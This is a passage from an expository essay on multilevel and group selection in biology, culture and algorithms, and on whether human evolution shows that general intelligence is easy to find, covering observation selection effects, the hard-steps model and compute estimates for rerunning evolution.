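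Defenders can make the rule always hold by recalculating b and c for each mix of types, but then, like the Price equation, it predicts nothing without the fitnesses. Van Veelen is therefore right about the simple rule, though his argument doesn't make Wynne-Edwards's theory more plausible. Whichever method we use, altruism requires groups that differ enough, and how much real groups differ has to be found by observation.

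### Beetles and hens

Selection between groups works well when people do the selecting. In the 1970s Michael Wade kept many small colonies of flour beetles. In one set, he founded each new round of colonies from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. After nine rounds, colonies in the first set averaged 178 adults and those in the second 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). In a third set, where Wade did not select between colonies, the average fell from more than 200 to about 50. Selection within the colonies was evidently reducing their size, and choosing the large ones mostly prevented that decline.

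Cannibalism is part of the explanation. A beetle that eats eggs and larvae gains food, but its colony shrinks. Cannibalism became more common in the lines selected for small colonies and less common in those selected for large ones.

Wynne-Edwards and his allies expected selection between groups to produce animals that limited their own breeding and lived in balance with their food supply. When Wade selected directly for small populations, the adults ate other beetles' young, especially the female young, instead of breeding less. Yudkowsky uses this result to warn against starting with a beautiful outcome and then looking for a reason why evolution would produce it, as he thinks the group selectionists did. If they had asked which heritable changes make a population smaller, cannibalism would have been an obvious candidate.

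The warning is a good one, but in the large colonies, selection between groups made the beetles less cannibalistic. In both lines, selection changed whatever heritable behaviour affected the number of adults, regardless of whether the change seemed kind or cruel.

Selection between groups benefited nearly everyone involved in William Muir's experiment with hens. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports the experiment, which began in 1982. Muir housed each family of hens with the same father in a shared cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole.

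| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens dying within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Mortality in generation 6 was about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive, and most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation. A breeder who picks the individual hens that lay the most may pick some that do well at their cage mates' expense. Muir's method accounts for this harm because it lowers the cage's output. But the hens in each cage were relatives, so kin selection describes the experiment equally well.

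Selection between groups does not require kinship. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes that Wade's groups of beetles were random, and that selecting individual beetles did not work. Similarly, leaf area in thale cress responded to selection between groups but not to selection of single plants. *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14* reports that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and found group selection effective in every one. The newest work with crops is less certain. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* has no control lines bred from the same starting seed, so the gains it reports may have another genetic cause.

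All these experimenters guaranteed conditions that favour selection between groups but are not usually guaranteed in nature. *Multilevel Selection With Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a study of quail, lists them: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and failed groups that leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. The experiments show that groups often have heritable differences for selection to act on, but they are not evidence that selection between wild groups is strong.

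### Crossing fitness valleys

Groups might also help evolution escape from local optima. Sewall Wright, who founded population genetics with Fisher and Haldane, proposed this idea. He had worked on livestock for the US Department of Agriculture. According to Grimmer, Wright thought that the best cattle came from many small herds bred separately, with the best herds exporting bulls to the rest, and that nature might work similarly.

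Wright's "shifting balance" theory has three phases. Small, isolated groups drift at random, and some cross a fitness valley. Selection then moves those groups up the peak on the other side. Finally, the groups on the highest peaks send out more migrants than the others, and these migrants spread the better combination of genes through the species. Fisher preferred large populations because they respond predictably to selection. Wright replied that a large population on a local peak would stay there.

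Dividing a species into isolated groups can greatly speed up the crossing of the valley described near the beginning, where mutations A and B each lower fitness by 1% but together raise it by 5%. Suppose a species has 10,000 members that do not exchange genes, and each mutation occurs once in a million births. In a single large population, A practically never spreads to everyone. There is about one carrier of A at any time, so B arises in a carrier about once in a million generations. The pair then spreads about one time in ten, so the crossing takes about 10 million generations. If the species instead consists of 100 separate groups of 100, A takes over one of the groups about every 32,000 generations, and the first group with both mutations appears within roughly 100,000 generations.

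That is a hundredfold improvement, but it covers only the first two phases. Jerry Coyne and colleagues argued in 1997 that few species are divided into groups as small and isolated as Wright's theory requires, and that fitter groups do not reliably send out more migrants. They also pointed out that recombination, the problem isolation was supposed to solve, returns in the third phase. If a migrant with both A and B arrives in a group that has neither, and the genes are on separate chromosomes, only a quarter of its offspring inherit both. A rare migrant with a 5% advantage therefore leaves about 0.53 offspring like itself, and the combination dies out. The combination can spread only if recombination separates the two genes in fewer than about 5% of offspring, or if so many migrants arrive that they often mate with one another.

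The explanation of intelligence does not need Wright's shifting balance process. Isolation may have helped populations cross a few fitness valleys, but most complex organs probably did not require many crossings, and large populations can cross valleys by other means. We also know of no step in the evolution of the brain that only Wright's process could explain.

### From cells to bodies

Every animal is a group of cells descended from single-celled ancestors that lived and reproduced on their own. Most of these cells now leave no descendants beyond the body they are in. Biologists call changes in which groups become individuals major transitions. Despite his criticism of Wynne-Edwards, Maynard Smith did as much as anyone to make these transitions a subject of study.

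Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) distinguish models in which groups differ in how many members they produce, as in the example of the altruists, from models in which groups differ in how many new groups they produce. They think only the second kind describes a causal process at the level of the group, because the first can be reduced to selection among individuals in different surroundings. Animals clearly fit the second kind, since bodies produce new bodies.

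Goldsby and colleagues used Avida, the world of self-copying programs, to study the conflict between a group and its members. They set up 400 groups in which each organism could be rewarded for only one of five tasks. The easiest tasks doubled an organism's speed and the hardest quadrupled it, so an organism did best within its group by doing the hardest task. Every 100 time units, they held tournaments, each between five randomly chosen groups, and copied the group whose members performed the widest variety of tasks.

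| Selection pressures | Average number of different tasks per group |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.89 |
| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Both | 4.51 |

Selection between groups was necessary for a division of labour, and it was strong enough to overcome the pressure on individuals. When the experimenters made every task slow down the organism that performed it, groups under both pressures still performed an average of 3.66 tasks. Holding tournaments every 500 time units instead of every 50 lowered the average only from 4.71 to 3.85. Migration reduced it much more. The average fell from 4.51 to 2.99 when 5% of offspring moved to another group, and to 2.05 when 20% did.

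In some groups, all the organisms were close relatives that took on different roles, like the cells of a body. Other groups contained several lineages, like a cell and its mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived independently. In these mixed groups, the lineages whose tasks earned the largest rewards limited their own reproduction, which allowed the others to survive. Wynne-Edwards was looking for this kind of restraint, and it evolved where an outside agent regularly replaced whole groups.

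Animals achieve the same thing mainly by starting life as a single cell. All the cells of a body then have the same genes apart from new mutations, so there is almost no heritable variation within the group and the second term of the two-level equation is close to zero. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* remarks on how well this works, since a human body's trillions of cells cooperate for decades with only a few turning cancerous. Cancer shows that the conflict never goes away completely, because a tumour is a lineage of cells that multiplies within the group while destroying it.

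Explaining human intelligence does require this kind of selection between groups. Most neurons in an adult brain never divide again, so they could not have evolved by competing with one another. Selection could shape them only through the success of the whole animal. We can call this selection between groups of cells or kin selection among genetically identical cells, but either way it had already led cells to cooperate in bodies long before brains existed.

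### Do cultures and firms evolve?

Human groups differ in their tools, rules and beliefs as well as in their genes. The cultural differences survive migration better, because newcomers tend to adopt local customs but cannot adopt local genes. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that differences between neighbouring countries account for about 8% of the variation in their people's cultural values and about 0.5% of their genetic variation. With these numbers as r in Hamilton's rule, a genetic tendency to help one's country would spread only if the benefit to others were more than 200 times the helper's loss. A cultural tendency would need a benefit of only about 12 times the loss.

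The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that selection between groups has built up practices whose purpose nobody fully understands. His best-known example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Amazon scrape, wash and boil it, and leave it for days before eating it. A few of these steps are enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but skipping the rest causes slow poisoning over years. A single person could hardly discover this by experiment, so copying the whole procedure makes sense.

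Branwen doubts that much of culture is like this. Firms, for example, vary and are subject to selection, but in his view they cannot copy themselves. A company consists of particular people and has nothing like DNA, so a division that becomes independent may lose whatever made its parent successful. Some firms are persistently far more efficient than their competitors, yet their descendants do not take over industry after industry. He thinks that, apart from gains due to new technology, the average corporation is hardly more efficient than it was 50 years ago.

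Branwen makes a similar case about cultures. They seldom die out, and when one does, the cause usually has little to do with most of its thousands of practices. Fashions and contact with neighbours also keep changing what people do, and selection may be only strong enough to remove the errors these changes introduce. He accepts that farming improved, since farmers get regular feedback on something important, but modern methods have still raised yields enormously. Most traditional medicine, he says, does not work at all. Henrich admits that harmful practices spread too, so Branwen thinks they disagree about quantity.

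A standard result in population genetics shows how Branwen's pessimism about medicine and Henrich's optimism about manioc can both be right. If a practice raises a group's success by a fraction s per generation, and a fraction m of the groups that have it lose it each generation, the practice can persist only if s is larger than about m. The share of groups without it then settles near m/s. If 5% of groups lose any given practice each generation, a remedy that improves a group's success by 1% disappears, while a food treatment that improves it by 50% survives in about nine groups out of ten.

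The values of s and m are hard to measure, but Branwen probably underestimates how much selection there is. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson collected records of warfare in New Guinea and found that between 2% and 31% of groups broke up or died out in each generation, depending on the region. Even at these rates, they calculated that one beneficial practice would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Groups also copy successful neighbours, which can spread practices much faster.

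Copying is also more reliable when people learn from several others. A learner who misunderstands a step one time in five can cut the error rate to about 6% by watching five people and doing what most of them seem to do. This works only if the errors are independent and most of the five people do the step correctly. Henrich and Boyd have argued on similar grounds that a culture can accumulate improvements even though no individual copies accurately.

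On firms, Branwen looks at the wrong unit, the company rather than the shop. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan studied American shops in the 1990s and found that almost all the growth in productivity came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. Many of the new shops were branches of national chains. A chain cannot produce a second company as good as itself, but it can open hundreds of similar branches, and these displace independent shops. Shops therefore undergo variation, selection and fairly accurate copying. Branwen's claim still holds for whole companies, whose success may depend on a founder or a few unusual people.

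Even where cultural selection is strong, a group's success does not prove that a particular custom was useful. If a group with good irrigation and useless medicine conquers its neighbours, both practices may spread. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) stresses that the two-level Price equation contains only covariances and assumes nothing about causes.

Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, rejects the whole approach. He thinks natural selection explains something only when things copy themselves accurately and the variants arise blindly. Empires and religions grow or last longer instead of leaving many copies, and people design their innovations. His requirement of accurate copying is too strict, as the chains of shops show, but his point about design is a good one. When people think up the variants and choose which to imitate, the process has foresight at almost every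 step, so its achievements are weak evidence of what a blind loop can do.

We can explain general intelligence without cultural group selection. An individual who learns a better way to make a spear benefits personally, so selection among individuals can favour brains that are good at learning from others, and useful techniques can spread from person to person. Selection between groups becomes important for practices that harm the individual but help the group, such as fighting for it or punishing cheats. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* reviews the evidence about such behaviour. If cultural group selection made large, peaceful societies possible, it may help explain how much people have achieved with their intelligence, since more people could then share and improve ideas.

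### Groups in algorithms

Programs avoid the copying problem that limits firms, because a computer can duplicate them exactly. Programmers can also decide how isolated the groups are and how often the best ones replace the rest, so they can create the conditions that Wright's critics thought were rare in nature.

The simplest version of selection between groups is the island model. The programmer divides a population into several islands, runs the usual evolutionary loop on each, and occasionally moves good candidates between them. In 2010 Jörg Lässig and Dirk Sudholt constructed a landscape and proved that islands with occasional migration find its best solution in polynomial time, while one large population or islands without migration almost always need exponential time. The islands have to be separate for long enough to explore different routes, and then connected so that all of them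 can build on the best discovery. But Lässig and Sudholt designed the landscape to show this advantage, and their proof doesn't show how common such problems are.

Some systems also select between islands. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, a language model writes new programs by modifying earlier ones. The system regularly erases the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a program from a surviving island. This is close to Wade's procedure with beetles.

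Frank interprets a wider range of algorithms as multilevel selection and distinguishes them by what the inner loop passes on. Organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation pass on only the genes they were born with, whereas in group selection a successful group passes on the results of selection within it. The capture-the-flag agents described earlier resemble such groups because each copy kept everything its original had learned. In 2018, Shauharda Khadka and Kagan Tumer introduced evolutionary reinforcement learning, which also combines a population with a faster learner. Agents compete in an outer loop, and an agent trained by gradient methods regularly joins them. The combination did better than either method alone on several simulated movement tasks.

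Even a single neural network can have two levels in this sense. The "lookahead" optimiser runs ordinary gradient descent for several steps, then moves a stored copy of the network part of the way toward the result. Stochastic weight averaging keeps training in the region around a good solution and averages the weights of the networks produced there. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the averaging improved the accuracy of several standard networks by less than one percentage point.

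Calling the last two methods group selection stretches the term, because nothing competes in either of them. Frank's equation fits them because it fits any change that can be divided into levels. The island model is a closer match, and its advantage depends on the landscape having fitness valleys to cross. On an easy landscape, such as one where fitness is the number of ones in a string, separate islands mostly repeat the same search.

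## Does human evolution show that intelligence is easy to find, and what would repeating it cost?

Natural selection produced the human brain without foresight, so many writers conclude that engineers, who have foresight, should be able to build something equally intelligent in much less time. The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people built aircraft. Moravec joked that with enough power even a shingle will fly. He thought AI researchers were struggling because their computers were too slow, just as aircraft builders had struggled when their engines were too weak.

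Moravec also claimed that nothing in nature can be impossibly hard to design. Testing every combination of 100 parts that each come in two versions takes 2^100 trials, but testing ten subassemblies of ten parts separately takes about 10,000. He thought that evolution and engineers both had to work in stages like this, so either could build what the other could.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do so, people can produce human-level AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. It follows that they will, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers listed several possible objections, including that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still describes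 the argument as common.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. The argument from problem difficulty is that blind search found intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and clever engineers will solve it by one method or another. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the search. Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers are good at finding what evolution found. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone confident enough in engineers doesn't need evolution's example.

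### The observation selection effect

Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is true whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, so our own existence doesn't show how easily it evolves. Shulman and Bostrom call this bias an observation selection effect.

The effect doesn't apply to every trait. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People would have been here to notice if bats and dolphins had no sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't ridiculously hard to evolve. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, because nobody could have noticed its absence.

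How much our existence tells us depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence also favours theories on which many observers like you exist.

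Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn this. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, and learning that you are in the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

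Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved civilisations as the reference class, the existence of human intelligence is no evidence either way. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because there would then be about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us as there would be if it were hard. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the biological evidence favoured the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not that hard.

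Humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period, and we see no aliens. These observations limit this conclusion slightly, because they rule out intelligence being so easy to evolve that it appears quickly everywhere and then spreads. SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. SIA also supports the evolutionary argument almost regardless of what biologists discover, which is strange for a question about brains. These problems are a reason to ask how far the biological record supports the argument under SSA alone.

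Some people think our own existence is informative. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises Daniel Whitmire's argument for this, which concerns the origin of life. A theory can deserve credit for a fact that everyone already knew, so Whitmire thinks we should ask how likely each theory made life on Earth before it began. Theories that make life easy do better on that test. The test would be right for a planet that somebody had picked out in advance and then checked for life, but nobody picked out Earth that way, and in a large enough universe some planets have inhabitants whether life starts easily or not. Whitmire's test therefore seems to need something like SIA to justify it.

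### Octopuses, crows and apes

Under SSA, the useful evidence comes from other branches of the tree of life. The physicist Don Page points out in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) that our ancestors had to take every step that led to us, however unlikely, so we can argue that a step was probable only if it happened outside our line. If one theory predicts clever animals outside the human line on 1% of planets with civilisations, and another predicts them on all such planets, finding these animals on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory relative to the first by 100.

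The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl in various ways, returning to its lair between attempts. Then it comes out, wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

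Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago, and Moravec reports that elephants wearing bells have stuffed them with mud before stealing bananas at night. Apes are our cleverest relatives but the weakest evidence that intelligence is easy to find. A chimpanzee probably inherited most of its abilities from ancestors it shares with us, so its intelligence largely did not evolve separately.

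Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined to what extent intelligence evolved separately in birds and mammals. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues followed the development of the pallium, the brain region that includes the mammalian cortex, in chicks, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing sensory information, but their embryos build them in different places, at different times and from different starting cells, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. The other two teams, led by Henrik Kaessmann and Stein Aerts, compared gene activity and its regulation in individual cells. They found that inhibitory neurons are much alike in birds and mammals, but many excitatory neurons have diverged. The circuits seem to have evolved at least twice, using some of the same components.

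The shared parts matter because evolving them could have been the lucky step. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems may have evolved only once. They compare this with eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages but all use opsin proteins and some of the same controlling genes. An obscure feature of the early worm could have made large brains possible later, and that feature could have been arbitrarily unlikely. Crows, elephants and apes also share some luck in their surroundings, since birds and mammals both diversified after an asteroid impact killed off the other dinosaurs. Octopuses are better evidence here because they live in the sea and their lineage split from ours so early.

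A clever animal may also have a kind of brain that could not evolve general intelligence. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn their methods into general intelligence. If octopus brains are similarly limited, the ease with which they evolved is weak evidence about how easily human intelligence evolves.

No other lineage has human-level intelligence, which could mean that the last stage of its evolution was hard, or that the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user and have caused many extinctions, so most civilisations might find themselves alone even if intelligence evolves easily. *Computation complexity of AGI design* takes the view that the last stage was hard, and imagines that the human mind has two parts. In this account, ordinary selection gradually improved an "easy" part, a "hard"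 part appeared by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and selection then quickly adapted the easy part to the hard one. One commenter replied that chimpanzees already solve problems and understand other minds, so any such leap must have come earlier. Nothing in the record rules out a later leap, but there is no positive evidence for one.

The separate evolution of learning, memory and tool use therefore supports only the limited conclusion that, once animals had nervous systems, selection could produce these abilities without extraordinary luck. This rules out a large part of the path to human intelligence as the source of any great difficulty.

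### The hard-steps model

The timing of life's history is the other main source of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. If intelligence took much less than 10 billion years to evolve on average, we should have appeared earlier. If it took about 10 billion years, the match with the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence, because the two processes have little to do with each other. Carter concluded that the average is probably much longer than 10 billion years, so most planets never produce intelligence. On the few that do, it has to evolve before the star dies, and it usually appears not long before.

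*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive half-lives to defend dismissing coincidence. Of about 3,000 half-lives in a published list, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year. The comparison assumes that evolutionary waiting times could vary as widely as half-lives do, but nobody knows whether they can.

Carter's model divides the path to intelligence into steps that have to happen in order. An easy step takes much less time on average than the planet has. A hard step takes much more. Let T be the time available, n the number of hard steps and a the average wait for one of them. Because a is so long, the chance that the step happens in any short interval dt is about dt/a throughout the planet's life. The chance that all n steps happen at a particular series of times is therefore the same for every series in the right order. On a planet that succeeds, the times look like n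 random points dropped onto a line and then sorted. They cut the line into n + 1 gaps, and each gap has an average length of

T / (n + 1)

When a planet completes a series of very unlikely evolutionary steps, the time each step took doesn't show how hard it was. Suppose a planet has 5 billion years to complete two steps in sequence, one of which takes 50 billion years on average and the other 5 trillion. Only about one planet in 20,000 completes both. On those planets, each step takes about 1.7 billion years on average, even though one is a hundred times harder than the other, and the time left at the end has the same average. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, add that the chance of success grows as T^n, where T is the time available and n is the number of hard steps. The same mathematics, they note, describes cancer,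 in which one cell has to collect several rare mutations within a lifetime.

Robin Hanson imagines a person who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. We hear only about attempts that open all five within the hour, and in a typical one the times are 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks stand out, but the 100-hour lock looks much like the one-hour lock, and so would a lock that took a million years on average.

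Estimates since Carter's put Earth's habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion left. If our evolution required n hard steps, the chance of completing them with at least a fifth of the period left is 0.8^n. This is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven, 1% for twenty and one in 5 billion for a hundred. Hanson and colleagues estimate about four steps from the time left and more than twelve from the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. They settle on a middle estimate of at least six.

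The model thus counts strongly against theories in which evolution needed hundreds of lucky breaks. It also makes a cluster of recent lucky breaks unlikely. If humans completed the seventh hard step and the other six were scattered randomly over the previous 4.4 billion years, the chance that any of the six falls within the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 0.8%. But the model can't put an upper limit on how difficult any single step was, because we would expect the same timeline whether its chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10^1000.

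Shulman concludes from this that if the hard steps came early, perhaps in the basic design of neurons, engineers might get little warning before AI went from being as capable as a mouse to being as capable as a person.

Catastrophes make it harder to estimate the number of hard steps. The model assumes that a step, once taken, is permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that had taken it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include such reversals. Planets where intelligence evolves will then tend to be those that completed the vulnerable steps quickly, before the next disaster, so several hard steps could lie close together in recent history. Shulman and Bostrom accept this but think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

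### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and people usually take that as a sign that it was improbable.

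Mills and colleagues give other explanations for an event that seems unique. It may have happened several times, with all but one lineage now extinct and no fossils to tell them apart. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a structure for photosynthesis about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have taken the available niche or changed the planet so that no other could succeed. Photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. Similarly, several human-like species may have been developing intelligence before ours displaced them.

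Oxygen could also explain why humans arrived so late, which Carter thought had no easy explanation. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level. Oxygen has reliably been that high for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. Open fires need nearly 88% of today's level. On this view, humans appeared soon after the planet became fit for them. Mills and colleagues claim only to have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

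Hanson objects in a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, that if there were no hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the gaps between the major events are roughly equal and also similar to the time Earth has left. The gaps between the five candidate events average 0.84 billion years, and about a billion years remain.

Equal gaps support the model less than they seem to. The model predicts equal gaps only on average over many planets. On any single planet, the gaps should vary like those between random points on a line. With five hard steps and an average gap of 0.84 billion years, the standard deviation should be about 0.7 billion years. The actual figure is 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so Earth's history is more regular than the model predicts. Researchers have also used even spacing as a test for which events count as hard steps, which partly explains the pattern. The similar length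 of time remaining is better evidence, but it is a single number with an uncertainty of half a billion years.

The evolutionary argument depends less on how many hard steps there were than on whether any of them involved brains, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen or reinvent the cell. If Mills and colleagues are right that geology caused most of the delay, that would suggest the search for intelligence was not the slow part.

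Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, do find a hard step near the end. They argue that two transitions were much harder than the rest, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. In each, a code was useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depended on the code. DNA describes the molecules that read DNA. If I is the interpreter that a code C specifies, and C is the code that organisms with that interpreter pass on, then evolution had to find a pair in which each reproduces the other:

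I = f(C) and C = g(I)

Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to such a pair, and that small disturbances push a population off them. However, parts that arrive one at a time can later become indispensable to each other, as in the earlier example of mutations A and B, so mutual dependence today does not show that both parts had to appear together. A crude code with a crude interpreter may have been better than nothing. The equations describe a successful outcome but do not give the probability of reaching it. If language was still a hard step, anyone who reran evolution from the first nervous systems would have to get past it, while an engineer could train a machine on the language people already have.

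### The cost of a rerun

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the search if luck was not the main factor. They start with the nervous system, assuming that engineers can skip everything before it. There are about 10^19 insects alive. Giving each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10^24 neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25. Humans before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, so they barely affect the total.

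The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A simple model needs about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) to run in real time. More abstract models need a hundred to a thousand times less, and the most detailed need about 10^10 FLOPS. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so Shulman and Bostrom consider simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, which requires the simulation to run a billion times faster than real time.

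| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOPS) | Total computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstract | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Most detailed | 10^10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. It would be right only if simulating a neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second.

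The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress at the existing rate would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate multiplies speed by about 10^15, which would just about reach 10^31 FLOPS but still be a thousand times too slow for 10^34.

The best-known later estimate is from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of its "biological anchors" is the total computation done by all nervous systems since they first evolved, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP. This is close to the total in the first row of the table because she also assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment perform about 10^25 operations per second. She gave this anchor a tenth of the weight in her forecast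 and based most of the rest on the size of the human brain.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing by a factor of four or five a year, those of 2026 used about 2 × 10^27. Cotra's figure is 50 trillion times that. Growth at the same pace would reach it in 20 to 23 years. Spending cannot rise that fast for so long, so computing would have to become far cheaper.

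### Why the real cost could be much higher or lower

These totals include only brains. Animals evolved in a world that already had weather, food, predators and laws of physics, and a programmer would have to simulate some of that. A detailed physical simulation could take vastly more computation than simulating the neurons, and one accurate down to the particles would be infeasible. Giving the creatures robot bodies in the real world would avoid the need to simulate a world, but they would then live at the speed of ordinary animals, and important developments might take millions of years.

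Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. A world of puzzles or abstract games, designed to reward reasoning at every level of difficulty, might need less computation and work better. The Avida experiments support rewarding the intermediate levels, though Avida's organisms eventually ran out of rewards.

Selecting directly for intelligence would save much more computation. Evolution spends much of its selection on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. It often selects against cleverness too, because large brains use energy and take time to mature, and in a dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. It also keeps producing mutations that have been lethal countless times before. At Worden's upper limit of 10 million bits for the brain's design, a total of 10^41 FLOP is 10^34 operations per bit, which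 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Nobody knows how much computation engineers could save when repeating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's figure to the scale of the largest training runs would take about 14, so 5 or 10 would be far too few and 25 would be more than enough. If neurons were simulated in the most detail, even 20 would be too few. These estimates are therefore too uncertain to show either that rerunning evolution is practical or that it never will be.

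### Is the estimate an upper bound?

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main objection is that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution needed is almost no guide to the amount engineers will need. He points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. How much computation a machine needs depends on its algorithm, and we can't predict from neuron counts which algorithms people will discover.

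In his 1976 essay, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time, and found the machine about a million times too slow. He thought engineers could close this gap in ten years and perhaps reach human equivalence by the next decade. Supercomputers passed a million PDP-10s in the 1990s, but human-level AI did not follow. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the computer scientist John McCarthy's files, warned that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power, though the computers of the time might already be fast enough if somebody knew how to program them.

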